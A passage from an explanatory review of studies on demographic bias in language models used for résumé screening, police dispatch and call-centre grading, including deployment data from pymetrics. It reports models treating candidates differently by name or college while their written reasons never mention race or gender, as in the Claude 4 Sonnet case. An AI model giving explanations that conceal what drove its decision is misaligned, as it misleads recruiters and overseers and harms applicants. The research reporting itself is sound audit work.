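| Debiasing of the model's embeddings at an extreme setting | 0.96 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning data rebalanced by pronoun | 0.94 | not applicable |
| All comments with identity terms removed from the fine-tuning data | not applicable | 0.93 |
| The same removal, without pretraining | not applicable | 0.09 |

The occupation results do not fit the strong hypothesis well. A classifier without pretraining had almost the same pattern of gaps as a pretrained one, and its accuracy was not much lower (80.4% against 86.3%). Debiasing reduced the pronoun score as intended, but the classifier was still 1.3 times more likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" than one whose biography used "she".

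The toxicity results are less clear. Removing pretraining or adding noise modestly reduced the median bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink. Without pretraining, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 67.4%, so that comparison is between a good classifier and a poor one.

Before any changes, the pretrained model's scores correlated with the application's gaps, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for identity terms. To find out why, Steed and colleagues used regression, which estimates how much of the variation in one quantity goes with each of several others. In the ordinary occupation classifier, the pronoun score alone accounted for 3% of the variation in the gaps. Adding the share of "she" biographies for each occupation in the fine-tuning data raised this to 50%. Across all the pretrained versions, an extra 10 percentage points of "she" biographies went with a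 6.5% higher true positive ratio.

The model's own associations mattered more in the toxicity task, but still less than the data. False alarms rose by 3.7% when the words the model attached to a group were much more negative, and by 6.3% when the toxic share of the group's mentions in the data was 10 percentage points higher.

Fixing the fine-tuning data may not be enough for a vendor, because the simple fixes researchers tried failed. Balancing the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation hardly changed the gaps. Removing every comment that mentioned an identity term didn't help a pretrained classifier either, which still labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. The original pattern disappeared only when the researchers removed both the comments and the pretraining.

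This last result is evidence that some bias does transfer. The pretraining text and the fine-tuning data contain many of the same stereotypes, so a model can learn a stereotype from one even when it is missing from the other. If the vendor of a résumé screener deletes all references to a group from an employer's past hiring records, the model may still use what it learned about that group from the web.

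Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, objected that the experiment's debiasing method mainly changed how the model represented gendered words, which are what the pronoun score measures. The score could therefore fall while the model kept its stereotypes about occupations. Using a separate classifier, they showed that debiased models retained a good deal of information about gender. They also found that each debiasing method could make a model look less biased than it was on some tests but not others. However, the experiment's method still performed best when they based the score on occupations instead, and the results without pretraining don't depend on that method at all. None of the methods they tested reliably reduced bias in applications when used alone.

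*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024) repeated much of the work with BERT at the bank Wells Fargo and mostly agreed with the original findings. Balancing pronouns failed again, but removing 75 other words that hinted at gender narrowed the occupation gaps.

### Prompted models keep the pattern of their biases

RoBERTa is tiny by current standards, and a vendor today may prompt a model without fine-tuning it. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested the hypothesis on prompted models in *Bias after Prompting*. They used four models with 7 to 70 billion weights and WinoBias, a standard set of 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients," the model has to decide who "he" is. Half of the sentences have a definite answer and half are ambiguous.

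Earlier researchers had usually measured the model and the application in different ways. This team used one measure for both:

selection bias of an occupation = rate of choosing it when the pronoun is male − rate of choosing it when the pronoun is female

The researchers calculated selection bias once from the probabilities each model gave to the next words, which they treated as the model's intrinsic bias, and again from its answers to multiple-choice prompts. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the two sets of results was at least 0.94 for every model. To summarise the size of the bias, they averaged its absolute value over the occupations.

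| Model | Average bias, next-word probabilities | Average bias, prompt without examples | Average bias, prompt with three examples | Correlation, prompt without examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0% | 9.9% | 11.2% | 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5% | 28.2% | 27.1% | 0.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1% | (see below) | 29.2% | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9% | 27.8% | 25.7% | 0.98 |

(The missing Mistral figure is left out because Sivakumar and colleagues print exactly the same results for it as for Llama 3 8B in every column, which looks like a copying error.)

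More than half of the bias in Llama 3 70B disappeared after prompting, despite the correlation of 0.94. Correlation measures whether the same occupations are biased in the same direction and by the same relative amounts, regardless of the overall size of the bias. If three occupations have biases of 40, 20 and −60 points before prompting and 20, 10 and −30 points afterwards, the correlation is 1, even though the average size of the bias has halved from 40 to 20 points.

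The models' ranking also changed between the two tests. Llama 3 8B had the most bias on next-word probabilities but less than Falcon or Mistral on prompts with three examples. Llama 3 70B was the least biased on both, so a vendor who chose it based on next-word probabilities would have chosen well. Those probabilities would have been a poor guide to how the other three models compared on the prompts.

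Correlations were also high on a question-answering test for stereotypes about age (at least 0.98) and socioeconomic status (at least 0.99). They were weaker for religion (at least 0.69), sexual orientation (0.47) and nationality (0.42). Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference to the gender result. Most of the models had been trained to follow instructions, so they were no longer just pretrained. But versions of Mistral and Falcon without this training also showed correlations of at least 0.96.

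The researchers then tried to remove the bias with better prompts. Llama 3 8B started with an average bias of 27.8%, and telling it to avoid bias lowered this only to 25.8%. Asking it to explain or reconsider its answers raised the figure slightly, to between 28% and 30%. A method that first replaced gendered terms with neutral placeholders cut the bias to 5.7%, but also lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points. The correlation with the original biases fell to 0.69 in Llama, but with the same method it was still 0.95 in Mistral and 0.93 in Falcon.

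Another approach was to state the opposite of the stereotype, for example that most drummers are women. In Llama 3 8B, this reduced the average bias to 9.3%, but the correlation became −0.47 because the bias reversed for many occupations. For an applicant, a reversed stereotype may be no better than the original. Giving the model 100 worked examples that contradicted stereotypes, with more examples for the occupations it was most biased about, lowered the average bias to 15.1% but left the correlation at 0.91, so a vendor that tracked only the correlation would have missed most of the improvement.

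Sivakumar and colleagues suggested that models with better reasoning respond better to such prompts, but their results don't support this well. Llama 3 70B did far better than Llama 3 8B on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, but its correlation stayed at 0.88 with neutral placeholders.

They said that their correlations do not show that a model's intrinsic bias causes its bias after prompting. But their main recommendation is to make pretrained models fairer so that the bias does not spread, which assumes roughly that causal link. The recommendation is plausible because both measurements use the same weights, but testing it would require changing the pretrained model and then prompting it again.

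### Why both results can hold

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled biographies can readily learn the patterns in them, whatever associations it started with. A prompted model keeps its existing weights and receives only a page or so of instructions, so it is unsurprising that its associations are similar to those of the pretrained model.

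An experiment with images suggests how fine-tuning can reduce differences between models. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP models, which match pictures with captions and which developers often build into larger systems. They adapted a range of CLIP models to answer questions about images and to write captions, then ran 28 correlations between the original models' biases and those of the new systems. They found no consistent relationship. During adaptation, the models' internal representations became more alike, whichever model the researchers had started with.

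The models in the two text studies also differ in size and design, and nobody has run both experiments on the same model, so it is impossible to say how much of the disagreement comes from the adaptation method and how much from the model.

Differences in measurement probably explain a good part of it too. Steed and colleagues compared pronoun probabilities in short sentences with errors on real biographies, whereas the Apple team gave the same model the same sentences in two formats. Using one measure for both stages makes the comparison cleaner but also makes a high correlation easier to get. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) cites earlier research in which a test of the model correlated strongly with bias in an application when both used the same dataset. When the test used a different dataset, the correlation vanished, and the test accounted for only 2.5% of the variation.

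It has also become harder to separate a model from its application. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Bias in Language Models* that a researcher could recover next-word probabilities by having the model complete a sentence many times and counting the results, so the same test would count as intrinsic or extrinsic depending on how the researcher programmed it. When they compared standard tests of gender and occupation with more realistic writing tasks, such as bedtime stories, the standard tests identified the least biased of seven models no more often than chance.

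*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested associations and decisions separately in eight newer models, using Chilean surnames, some of which are typical of the country's elite. The models divided 100 probability points among levels of social status for a person with a given surname. In paired tests of the surnames, they also scored invented candidates for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid.

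Seven of the eight models clearly associated elite surnames with higher status. Gemini 3.6 Flash rated the probability of high status 62 points higher for elite surnames than for common ones, yet it scored candidates with either kind of surname practically the same. Llama 4 Maverick had the weakest association of the seven, at 7 points, and was the only model with a detectable, though very small, preference for candidates with elite surnames. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the preference for elite candidates was 0.20 and not statistically significant.

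That correlation is weak evidence in either direction. With eight models, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, and when hardly any model shows bias in its decisions, an association score has little to predict. The more useful finding is that five of the models, despite their associations, passed a strict test for showing no meaningful difference in how they treated elite and common surnames. However, the invented candidates came with clear evidence of their merits, and a surname may matter more on a real résumé.

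Qwen 3.7 Max also scored candidates lower whenever a surname was included, by about 3 points for elite and common names and nearly 6 for rare ones. A test of associations would not have revealed this unexpected result, which Abdullah X attributed to the presence of a name rather than to status. If a résumé screener behaved the same way, a vendor could find out only by including résumés with no name and with unusual names in its tests.

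### What a score on the base model tells a deployer

A pretrained model's low score on a bias test is weak evidence that an application built on it will be fair. The model may have learned to pass that particular test, or the test may cover the wrong situations. Ramos and colleagues found that the CLIP model with the fourth-lowest gender bias across a whole set of images had the highest bias on pictures with guitars. Similarly, an employer hiring for one kind of job uses only a small part of what the model can do, and the overall score may be a poor measure of bias in that part.

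A poor score is more useful, particularly if the screener relies on prompting alone, because it suggests which groups and occupations to test first. If the base model strongly associates nursing with women, a hospital should run paired tests of gender for nursing jobs before less stereotyped ones. The score doesn't show whether the screener will be biased, or by how much, so it isn't sufficient reason to reject the model.

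If the vendor has fine-tuned the screener on past hiring decisions, the base model's score matters less, and the employer should ask what was in those records. It should not assume the records were safe to train on because they included equal numbers of men and women.

Most of the studies that compared whole models found that bias test scores were a poor way to choose between them. A vendor deciding between two models would do better to build its screener on each and compare the selection rates.

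## What do tests that imitate real use find?

The simplest paired test submits the same bare résumé under different names. Researchers have also run tests that resemble a finished product, with an employer's name and values, a strict hiring rule, a recorded customer call or an emergency to triage. These have often revealed bias that plainer tests missed, although one recent hiring study found very little. In hiring, the gaps between groups range from almost nothing to about 12 percentage points. Bias tends to be largest in borderline cases, and it isn't always against the group one would expect.

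### An employer's details can bring a bias back

In early paired tests of language models in hiring, a sentence in the prompt telling the model not to discriminate removed most differences in results between names. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether the instruction still worked when the prompt was more like one an employer would write.

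One test gave a model more than 100 real résumés from people in information technology, each in versions whose names and pronouns signalled a Black man, a Black woman, a White man or a White woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fair hiring. The model then answered yes or no on whether the candidate should get an interview. In the realistic version, the prompt also named the company and included text about its culture from its public careers page.

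The table gives the results for Meta, the owner of Facebook, averaged over the four instructions. The gap is the share of Black candidates accepted minus the share of White candidates accepted, in percentage points. The last three columns are for the realistic version.

| Model | Gap, plain test | Gap, with Meta's details | White candidates accepted | Black candidates accepted | Selection rate ratio |
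|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 33.9% | 45.5% | 0.75 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 48.3% | 58.6% | 0.82 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 | 63.2% | 72.1% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 44.8% | 53.2% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 56.1% | 62.7% | 0.90 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 81.2% | 85.1% | 0.95 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 78.5% | 80.7% | 0.97 |

Every model favoured Black candidates once the prompt described Meta. Women also got more interviews than men, though usually by a smaller margin. The researchers suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page, such as its wish for "as many different voices as we can get", caused the gaps. But when they deleted it and retested the three commercial models, the gaps stayed about the same. Details from General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

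The employer's details also made the models stricter, which may explain much of the change. In the plain test, most of the models accepted at least 80% of candidates, so few résumés were borderline enough for a name to change the decision. With Meta's details, Mistral's overall acceptance rate fell from 87% to 40% and Gemma-3 12B's from 86% to 53%. These two models had the largest gaps, and the two that still accepted around 80% had the smallest. The experiment doesn't show whether the company text triggered the bias or only made more candidates borderline. Either way, a vendor that tests its screener with a lenient prompt could miss a bias that appears when an employer's details make the screener stricter.

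Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer changed the results again. With Meta's details, Gemini 2.5 Flash's racial gap disappeared, though GPT-4o's was still nearly 4 points. Karvonen and Marks then added a rule to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. Gemini's gap returned, at about 7 points. GPT-4o's hardly moved, from 3.8 to 4.6 points, but the model now accepted far fewer people, so its selection rate ratio dropped sharply:

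without the rule: 77.9% ÷ 81.8% = 0.95

with the rule: 17.7% ÷ 22.3% = 0.79

A strict cutoff had the same effect in the earlier example with normal curves. GPT-4o's ratio between men and women was only 0.67 under the rule.

When told to take the top 10% of candidates, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted about 62%, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly all of them. An employer therefore can't infer how strict a screener is from the wording of its prompt. The bias is also hard to predict. Mistral had a gap of almost 6 points when the prompt included both General Motors' details and the top-10% rule, about half its gap with Meta's details and no such rule.

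Every reported result comes from prompts that included an instruction against bias. The company details may have weakened that instruction, or the instruction may have pushed the models to favour Black candidates and women. One of the four instructions explicitly forbade favouring historically disadvantaged groups, and Gemini's gap under it was still 10.8 points, which is some evidence against the second explanation. The prompts usually gave a job title but no detailed job description, which is an important difference from a real screener's prompts. The developers have since replaced all the commercial models in the study, so the exact figures are of little use for judging a product on sale today.

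### Hiding the name does not hide the group

Some employers remove names from applications to prevent bias. To test whether this is enough, Karvonen and Marks took anonymised résumés and added a line saying the candidate was active in a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard University or Morehouse College) or a mostly White one in the same cities (Georgetown University or Emory University).

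With Meta's details in the prompt, all four open models accepted more candidates from the historically Black colleges, by about 2 to 8 percentage points on average. Colleges also differ in prestige and specialisms, so this comparison isolates race less well than changing a candidate's name. However, the gap mostly disappeared when the researchers neutralised the models' internal representations of race and gender, which they had located using a separate set of invented cases. This suggests the models were inferring race from the college.

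A recruiter is unlikely to notice this bias from a model's written reasons. The researchers used keyword searches and GPT-4o to check the reasons three commercial models gave in cases where they showed bias, and found no mention of race or gender. They then looked at Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where Black candidates and women had an interview rate 10 to 11 points higher. The model reversed its decision on 63 résumés when only the name and pronouns changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

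In one of these cases, the candidate had about 20 years of experience, mostly in the military, and a degree in electrical engineering. When the name on the résumé was Tamika Williams, the model's response mentioned the military background and the résumé's unpolished format, described the skills as transferable, and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, the response listed the same strengths and weaknesses but concluded that they might keep him out of the top tier. Either explanation would look reasonable to a recruiter who saw only one. Some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance, as borderline decisions often do, but chance does not easily explain a 10-point gap between groups.

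### A study of Indian hiring found much less

Roy, Majumdar and Deb reached a more favourable conclusion in *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026). They built a test around 14 jobs in India, in fields such as software, law, medicine and teaching. For each job, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote a baseline résumé with exactly the required qualifications. The researchers then made 14 variants of each baseline by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones, for 210 résumés in all. Fifteen people with experience in these fields compared pairs of résumés, and their preferences matched the intended order about 80% of the time.

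The study compared six ways of asking a model for a judgment, including yes-or-no decisions, scores and rankings. But it tested the effect of names only on scores from 0 to 100, so its finding on bias doesn't cover the other five. In the main name test, the researchers gave each résumé 80 different names. Some of the surnames belonged to the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects because of historical discrimination. None of the four models showed a statistically significant difference in scores between these surnames and the others.

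A second test used 400 first names associated with men or women from five groups: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian. Three of the four models showed no significant differences, but Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29. It gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. Roy and colleagues concluded that the name tests showed little or no bias in any of the models, which understates Nemotron's bias.

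Whether a 7-point gap matters depends on how an employer uses the score. The researchers found that a cutoff of 56 best matched Nemotron's scores to its own yes-or-no decisions. Both groups of names scored well above that, so a screener using that cutoff would pass both groups. With a cutoff of 80, the typical South Asian woman would get an interview and the typical Hispanic man with the same résumé would not.

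Some individual scores also differed widely, usually after the researchers had weakened a résumé. GPT-OSS-120B gave a software engineer's complete résumé 85 under both Pooja Nadar, whose surname the study classifies as Scheduled Caste or Tribe, and Pooja Duraisamy, whose surname is in the comparison group. After the researchers removed two qualifications, it gave Nadar 55 and Duraisamy 78. In another case, Nemotron gave the candidate from the protected group 78 and the other 55. The researchers picked out these examples afterwards, and the differences have no consistent direction, so they look more like instability than caste bias, though instability can still harm an applicant who gets the lower score.

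The two hiring studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Karvonen and Marks | Roy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés | Real, from one field | Written by an AI model for 14 jobs |
| Information about the job | A job title and the company's culture | Required and preferred qualifications |
| Answer in the name tests | Yes or no | A score from 0 to 100 |
| Signs of group membership | Names with pronouns, or a college | Full names with caste-linked surnames, or first names |
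| Models | Eight, including leading commercial ones | Four newer models with public weights |

The results most likely differ because the models were given different information about the job. A model with a list of required qualifications can check each one against the résumé, whereas a model that has to judge whether someone suits Meta's culture has more room to rely on its own associations. The clean résumés would also reduce that room, since each stated plainly what the candidate could do, but real résumés are often vaguer. Roy and colleagues suggest that a clear job description explains why their models showed little bias when scoring candidates but produced skewed names when asked to invent job holders. Asked to name orthopaedic surgeons, for instance, the models almost never chose a woman's name.

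But the other differences could also matter. First names alone are a weaker signal than a full name with pronouns, and the newer models may be fairer. One study also pooled its results over more than 100 résumés, so it could detect a small, steady preference that the other might miss with 14 jobs. Nobody has yet changed these features one at a time. A vendor could learn a lot by running the same résumés with and without a detailed list of requirements.

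### Police dispatch shows the effect of unclear cases

A study outside hiring more directly supports the idea that bias appears when the evidence doesn't settle the decision. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to rate the priority of emergency calls from 1 (no officer needed) to 5 (an immediate danger that requires specialists). The scale was based on one that US dispatch centres use.

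The researchers wrote 15 incidents, each in two versions. In five, a person either wore Islamic dress or had a Muslim name, or the caller gave no such detail. In another five, the caller either described a suspect as a Black man or did not mention race. The last five changed whether someone in the incident was a man or a woman. Each model judged each version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin Chinese, with different opening and closing phrases, which made 19,800 answers in all. For each incident, model and language:

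shift = average priority of the first version − average priority of the second version

A shift of 1 means that the detail moved the call by a whole priority level.

Six incidents were violent attacks or hostage situations already in progress. In these, the models gave nearly the same answer whoever was involved, and the average size of the shift was 0.015. The average was 0.207 in the other nine incidents, which were less clear, such as a man loitering near a monument or an overheard domestic dispute. All 34 shifts of half a level or more came from these nine. Guey and colleagues point out that human dispatchers are also less accurate on calls about incidents that are not in progress.

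This comparison is informative, but it somewhat overstates the support for the theory because the averages ignore whether a shift was up or down, so random variation adds to them instead of canceling out. If every model gives the same answer to every version of a clear call, that call has no random variation to add. Part of the difference between 0.015 and 0.207 could therefore be noise, but not all of it, because in several of the unclear incidents most models moved in the same direction. For example, when a man left a backpack in a subway station and walked away, signs that he was Muslim raised the priority in 9 of the 11 models in English, and the average increase across all 11 was 0.385 levels.

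The same signs lowered the average priority by 0.233 levels when the man was loitering near a monument, mostly because of a few models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered the priority by 1.667 levels in English and by 2 in Mandarin. When a caller reported that a man had followed her home, describing him as Black lowered the average priority by 0.220 levels in English. When the caller was being followed, being a woman raised the priority. A single stereotype that Muslims or Black men are dangerous would not produce this pattern.

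The average size of the gender shift was greater in Mandarin (0.154) than in English (0.079), while the race shift was greater in English (0.109) than in Mandarin (0.055). A dispatch centre or employer that works in two languages would need to test in both.

The comparison call in the race and religion tests didn't describe the suspect, so some of the effect may come from giving any description, rather than from race or religion. A version with a White man would have helped to separate these effects. The 30 repetitions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they changed only the caller's opening and closing words. They show that a model reliably responds differently to one story about a backpack depending on how the suspect is described, but not how it would respond to reports of other abandoned bags.

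Medical simulations have found similar effects. Guey and colleagues cite several studies of emergency departments, including a 2025 paper by Omar and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. In these studies, details such as a patient's race, gender or housing status changed how severe the models judged a case to be and what treatment they recommended. A doctor's notes contain more structured evidence than a phone call, but many symptoms are just as open to interpretation.

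For the résumé screener, the equivalent of an unclear call is an applicant who meets most of the requirements and falls just short of the cutoff. The employer most wants help deciding whether to interview applicants like this. A vendor that tests only excellent and hopeless candidates might find no bias.

### Cultural cues change more verdicts than names

Most paired tests change only a name, but people reveal much more about themselves when they write or speak. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) of the software company Observe.AI measured how much this extra information affects the grades that models give call-centre workers. Employers use such grades in decisions about pay and promotion.

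The researchers ran 18 models on 3,000 transcripts of real customer calls. For each call, a model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the worker had greeted the customer. The researchers then changed something about the worker that should not affect the answer and asked again. Their main measure was:

flip rate = number of verdicts that changed ÷ number of verdicts compared

Changing the worker's gender, through the name and pronouns, flipped 6.8% of verdicts on average. Using a name from a different ethnic group flipped 6.0%. Adding cultural or linguistic cues to the name, such as a few words of Spanish from a Hispanic worker, raised that rate to 9.7%. So a vendor that tested only names would have missed more than a third of the changes found with the added cues.

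A verdict can flip in either direction, so these rates don't show which group lost out. Some verdicts would also have changed if a model had graded the same transcript twice. A few words of Spanish could affect how well a call goes if the customer doesn't understand them. The researchers used Claude 4 Sonnet to check that each edited transcript kept its meaning, but a language model may not be a reliable judge of that. Comparing 6.0% with 9.7% is more useful than looking at either figure alone, although the extra editing may account for some of the increase.

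Averaged over all the changes the researchers tried, the models' flip rates ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%. Larger models and those with more safety training were generally more consistent, but a model that graded more accurately was not necessarily more consistent. Information about the worker's past performance had the largest effect, flipping up to 16.4% of verdicts. An earlier unfair grade could therefore influence the next one, although this effect is not in itself bias against a social group. A résumé screener that is given a recruiter's old notes on an applicant may have the same problem.

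### Some apparent bias is noise

A model can give different answers to the same input, so a difference between its answers for two names may be due to chance. When a test compares more than two groups, chance alone tends to produce a larger gap between the highest and lowest scores. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, discovered this through a mistake in their earlier draft. They had compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores of six groups with the gap between two runs on the same input. The first gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial bias.

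The more scores there are, the further apart the highest and lowest tend to be, even if the names have no effect. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of σ, the expected gap is 1.128σ for two scores and 2.534σ for six:

2.534σ ÷ 1.128σ ≈ 2.25

So nearly all of the apparent bias would have appeared with no bias at all. Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. Suppose a model accepts a borderline candidate 10% of the time, whatever the name. The chance that two versions of the résumé get different answers is:

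2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

With six versions, the chance that they don't all get the same answer is:

1 − 0.1⁶ − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

A tester who reported that the decision depended on the name in 47% of cases would be mistaking pure chance for an effect of the name. To avoid this error, testers can run each résumé several times under the same name, measure how much the results vary, and calculate how large a gap among six versions that variation alone would produce.

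Morla and colleagues applied this correction to 7,909 decisions by four models on hiring, loans and medical urgency. The invented profiles were identical apart from names that suggested a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. After the correction, a consistent difference between groups remained in only four combinations of model and prompt. All four involved hiring, and in each, profiles with names that suggested White men scored lowest. The difference was 0.16 to 0.31 of the standard deviation of a model's repeated scores. If repeated scores for the same résumé had a standard deviation of 4 points, the groups' scores would differ by about 0.6 to 1.2 points.

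The researchers also wanted to know whether AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, are less fair in their decisions than in what they say. They expected that this might be so, and that bias would stay the same or grow as the prompts became more elaborate, from a direct request for a decision to one that had the model imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic. Neither pattern appeared as predicted. But every "agent" was a single request to a model. In one version the model could ask for more information about the applicant, but it received nothing and decided anyway. The results therefore don't show whether bias builds up in a hiring agent that searches for candidates, writes to them and acts on their replies.

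The order in which a model sees candidates can matter more than their names. Roy and colleagues found that all four models they tested chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. When it came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time, so the weaker candidate was more likely to win. They also cite a 2026 audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, in which order and the test's handling of ties had effects about as large as the demographic differences. If a vendor's test always put the men's résumés first, an order effect could look like a preference for women or conceal a preference for men.

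### The favoured group differs between studies

Karvonen and Marks found that their models favoured Black candidates and women, and the small differences in *AgentFairBench* also went against White men. Other findings conflict with these in part. Both hiring studies cite a large experiment by An and colleagues (2025). Roy and colleagues report that women's names got higher scores in that experiment but Black men's names got lower ones. Hofmann and colleagues' dialect study, described earlier, found a clear bias against writers of African American English.

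Safety training could explain some of this, if it makes models overcorrect when a name or description makes someone's race obvious but not when the only sign is a dialect. Guey and colleagues raise overcorrection as one possible reason why describing a suspect as Black lowered the priority of some calls, but say their data can't confirm or rule it out. The college results don't fit this explanation neatly, because the models favoured graduates of a historically Black college even though a college is a less direct sign of race than a name. Models may treat a college with a well-known link to Black Americans much like an explicit label, but not treat a dialect that way.

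An employer can't rely on a bias in one direction to cancel a bias in the other, because each harms different people. Suppose a screener overrates women for office jobs and underrates them for warehouse jobs by the same amount. The employer's overall figures could look even while qualified men lose office jobs and qualified women lose warehouse jobs. The dispatch study found a similar pattern, in which signs that a man was Muslim raised the priority of the backpack call and lowered that of the loitering call. Averaging the two would have hidden most of both effects.

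## What has been seen in systems already in use?

Averages hid opposite effects in the dispatch experiment and have also hidden gaps in real hiring. Researchers and journalists have measured bias in a few systems that were making decisions about real people, or have tested models on real users' messages. Only some of these cases involve a pretrained model, and none involves a résumé screener built on a general-purpose language model.

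### Four million job applications

The largest set of records comes from pymetrics, a vendor whose software screened applicants for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues analysed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026). Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the job from those of random people in its database. The software recommended applicants whom the model scored above 0.5 out of 1. The average position drew 2,404 applications, so a recruiter was unlikely to look at anyone the software had not recommended.

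The vendor's researchers had pooled the results for all positions and found no selection rate ratio below 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from the pooled data, but they also calculated the ratio for each position separately because, under US guidelines, discrimination is judged job by job. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap remained statistically significant after they corrected for testing many positions.

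| Group | Share recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled selection rate ratio | Positions with adverse impact on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

The positions with adverse impact on Black applicants were popular, receiving about 40,000 applications from Black applicants, or 26% of all those they made. If the software had selected these applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group, it would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications. The same calculation for Asian applicants gives another 29,320.

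About 60% of applicants did not give their race, and the researchers left out any position where fewer than 30 people in a group had given theirs. They therefore expect they undercounted the problem. They also had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so the gaps justify an investigation but don't prove that the models were unfair or unlawful.

A test before launch could have found only some of the gaps. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built, and outside researchers it funded confirmed that it had done so during training for the seven models they inspected. The games also contained no names or other explicit signs of race. Gaps probably appeared anyway partly because the people who applied for a particular job differed from the people in Pymetrics's test data. Pymetrics stored game results, so it could have run each new model on thousands of earlier applicants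 and found the gaps that didn't depend on who applied. To find the rest, it would have had to count recommendations by position once applications came in.

Since pymetrics trained a separate model for each job, this isn't a case of bias transfer from a pretrained model. It still matters for the résumé screener, because a vendor that reports one ratio for all its clients could hide the same kind of gap.

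### People whom every system turns away

The pymetrics data also made it possible to follow one person across several employers. Of the applicants who tried for four positions, 10% got no recommendation at all, and of those who tried for ten, 4% got none. Some people will always be unlucky, so the question is how many would fail everywhere if the decisions had nothing to do with each other. On average, the software turned down 41.8% of applications. If four positions each did so independently, the share of people with no recommendation would be:

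0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418 ≈ 0.03

That is less than a third of the real figure. Bommasani and colleagues calculated the expected share more exactly, using each position's own rejection rate, and the real share was higher for every number of applications.

They compared this with an earlier experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every company ignored was about what independent decisions would produce. The researchers inferred that reliance on a single vendor may cause the extra rejections. But the comparison probably overstates the vendor's effect, because Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and weak ones would fail repeatedly even if every employer used different software.

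Only 42 models served more than one employer, and few people were assessed by the same model twice. A more common cause was probably that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so different models judged the same information in similar ways. To see whether applying elsewhere could have helped, the researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of all applicants through 495 models. Each of the 939 people for whom this produced results got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But a person applying to a realistic range of jobs would need about 25 applications to bring the chance of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

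Similar failures occur outside hiring. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups et al., 2023) found in several settings that deployed models tended to fail the same people, and that improving the models mostly didn't help. The difficulty of the cases explains some of this pattern, since in dermatology the cases that human specialists got wrong partly predicted the ones that the models got wrong. Shared training data or components may explain some of the rest.

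Twenty screeners built on one language model would share a very large component, but their prompts and cutoffs would differ, and none of these studies measured how much those differences would reduce shared rejections. An employer testing only its own screener could not discover that other employers' screeners reject the same applicants, but a vendor could by running the same applicants through all its clients' versions before launch. Applicants can usually only suspect the pattern, as the plaintiff did in the US case *Mobley v. Workday*.

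### Words that nobody said

Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, is the clearest example of a general-purpose model that has a known fault and that other companies have built into products. It sometimes adds sentences that nobody said. For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested it on 13,140 short recordings of Americans doing things such as retelling *Cinderella*. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers ran the recordings through Whisper twice in the spring of 2023. Invented text usually changed between runs, so they checked by hand the transcripts that differed.

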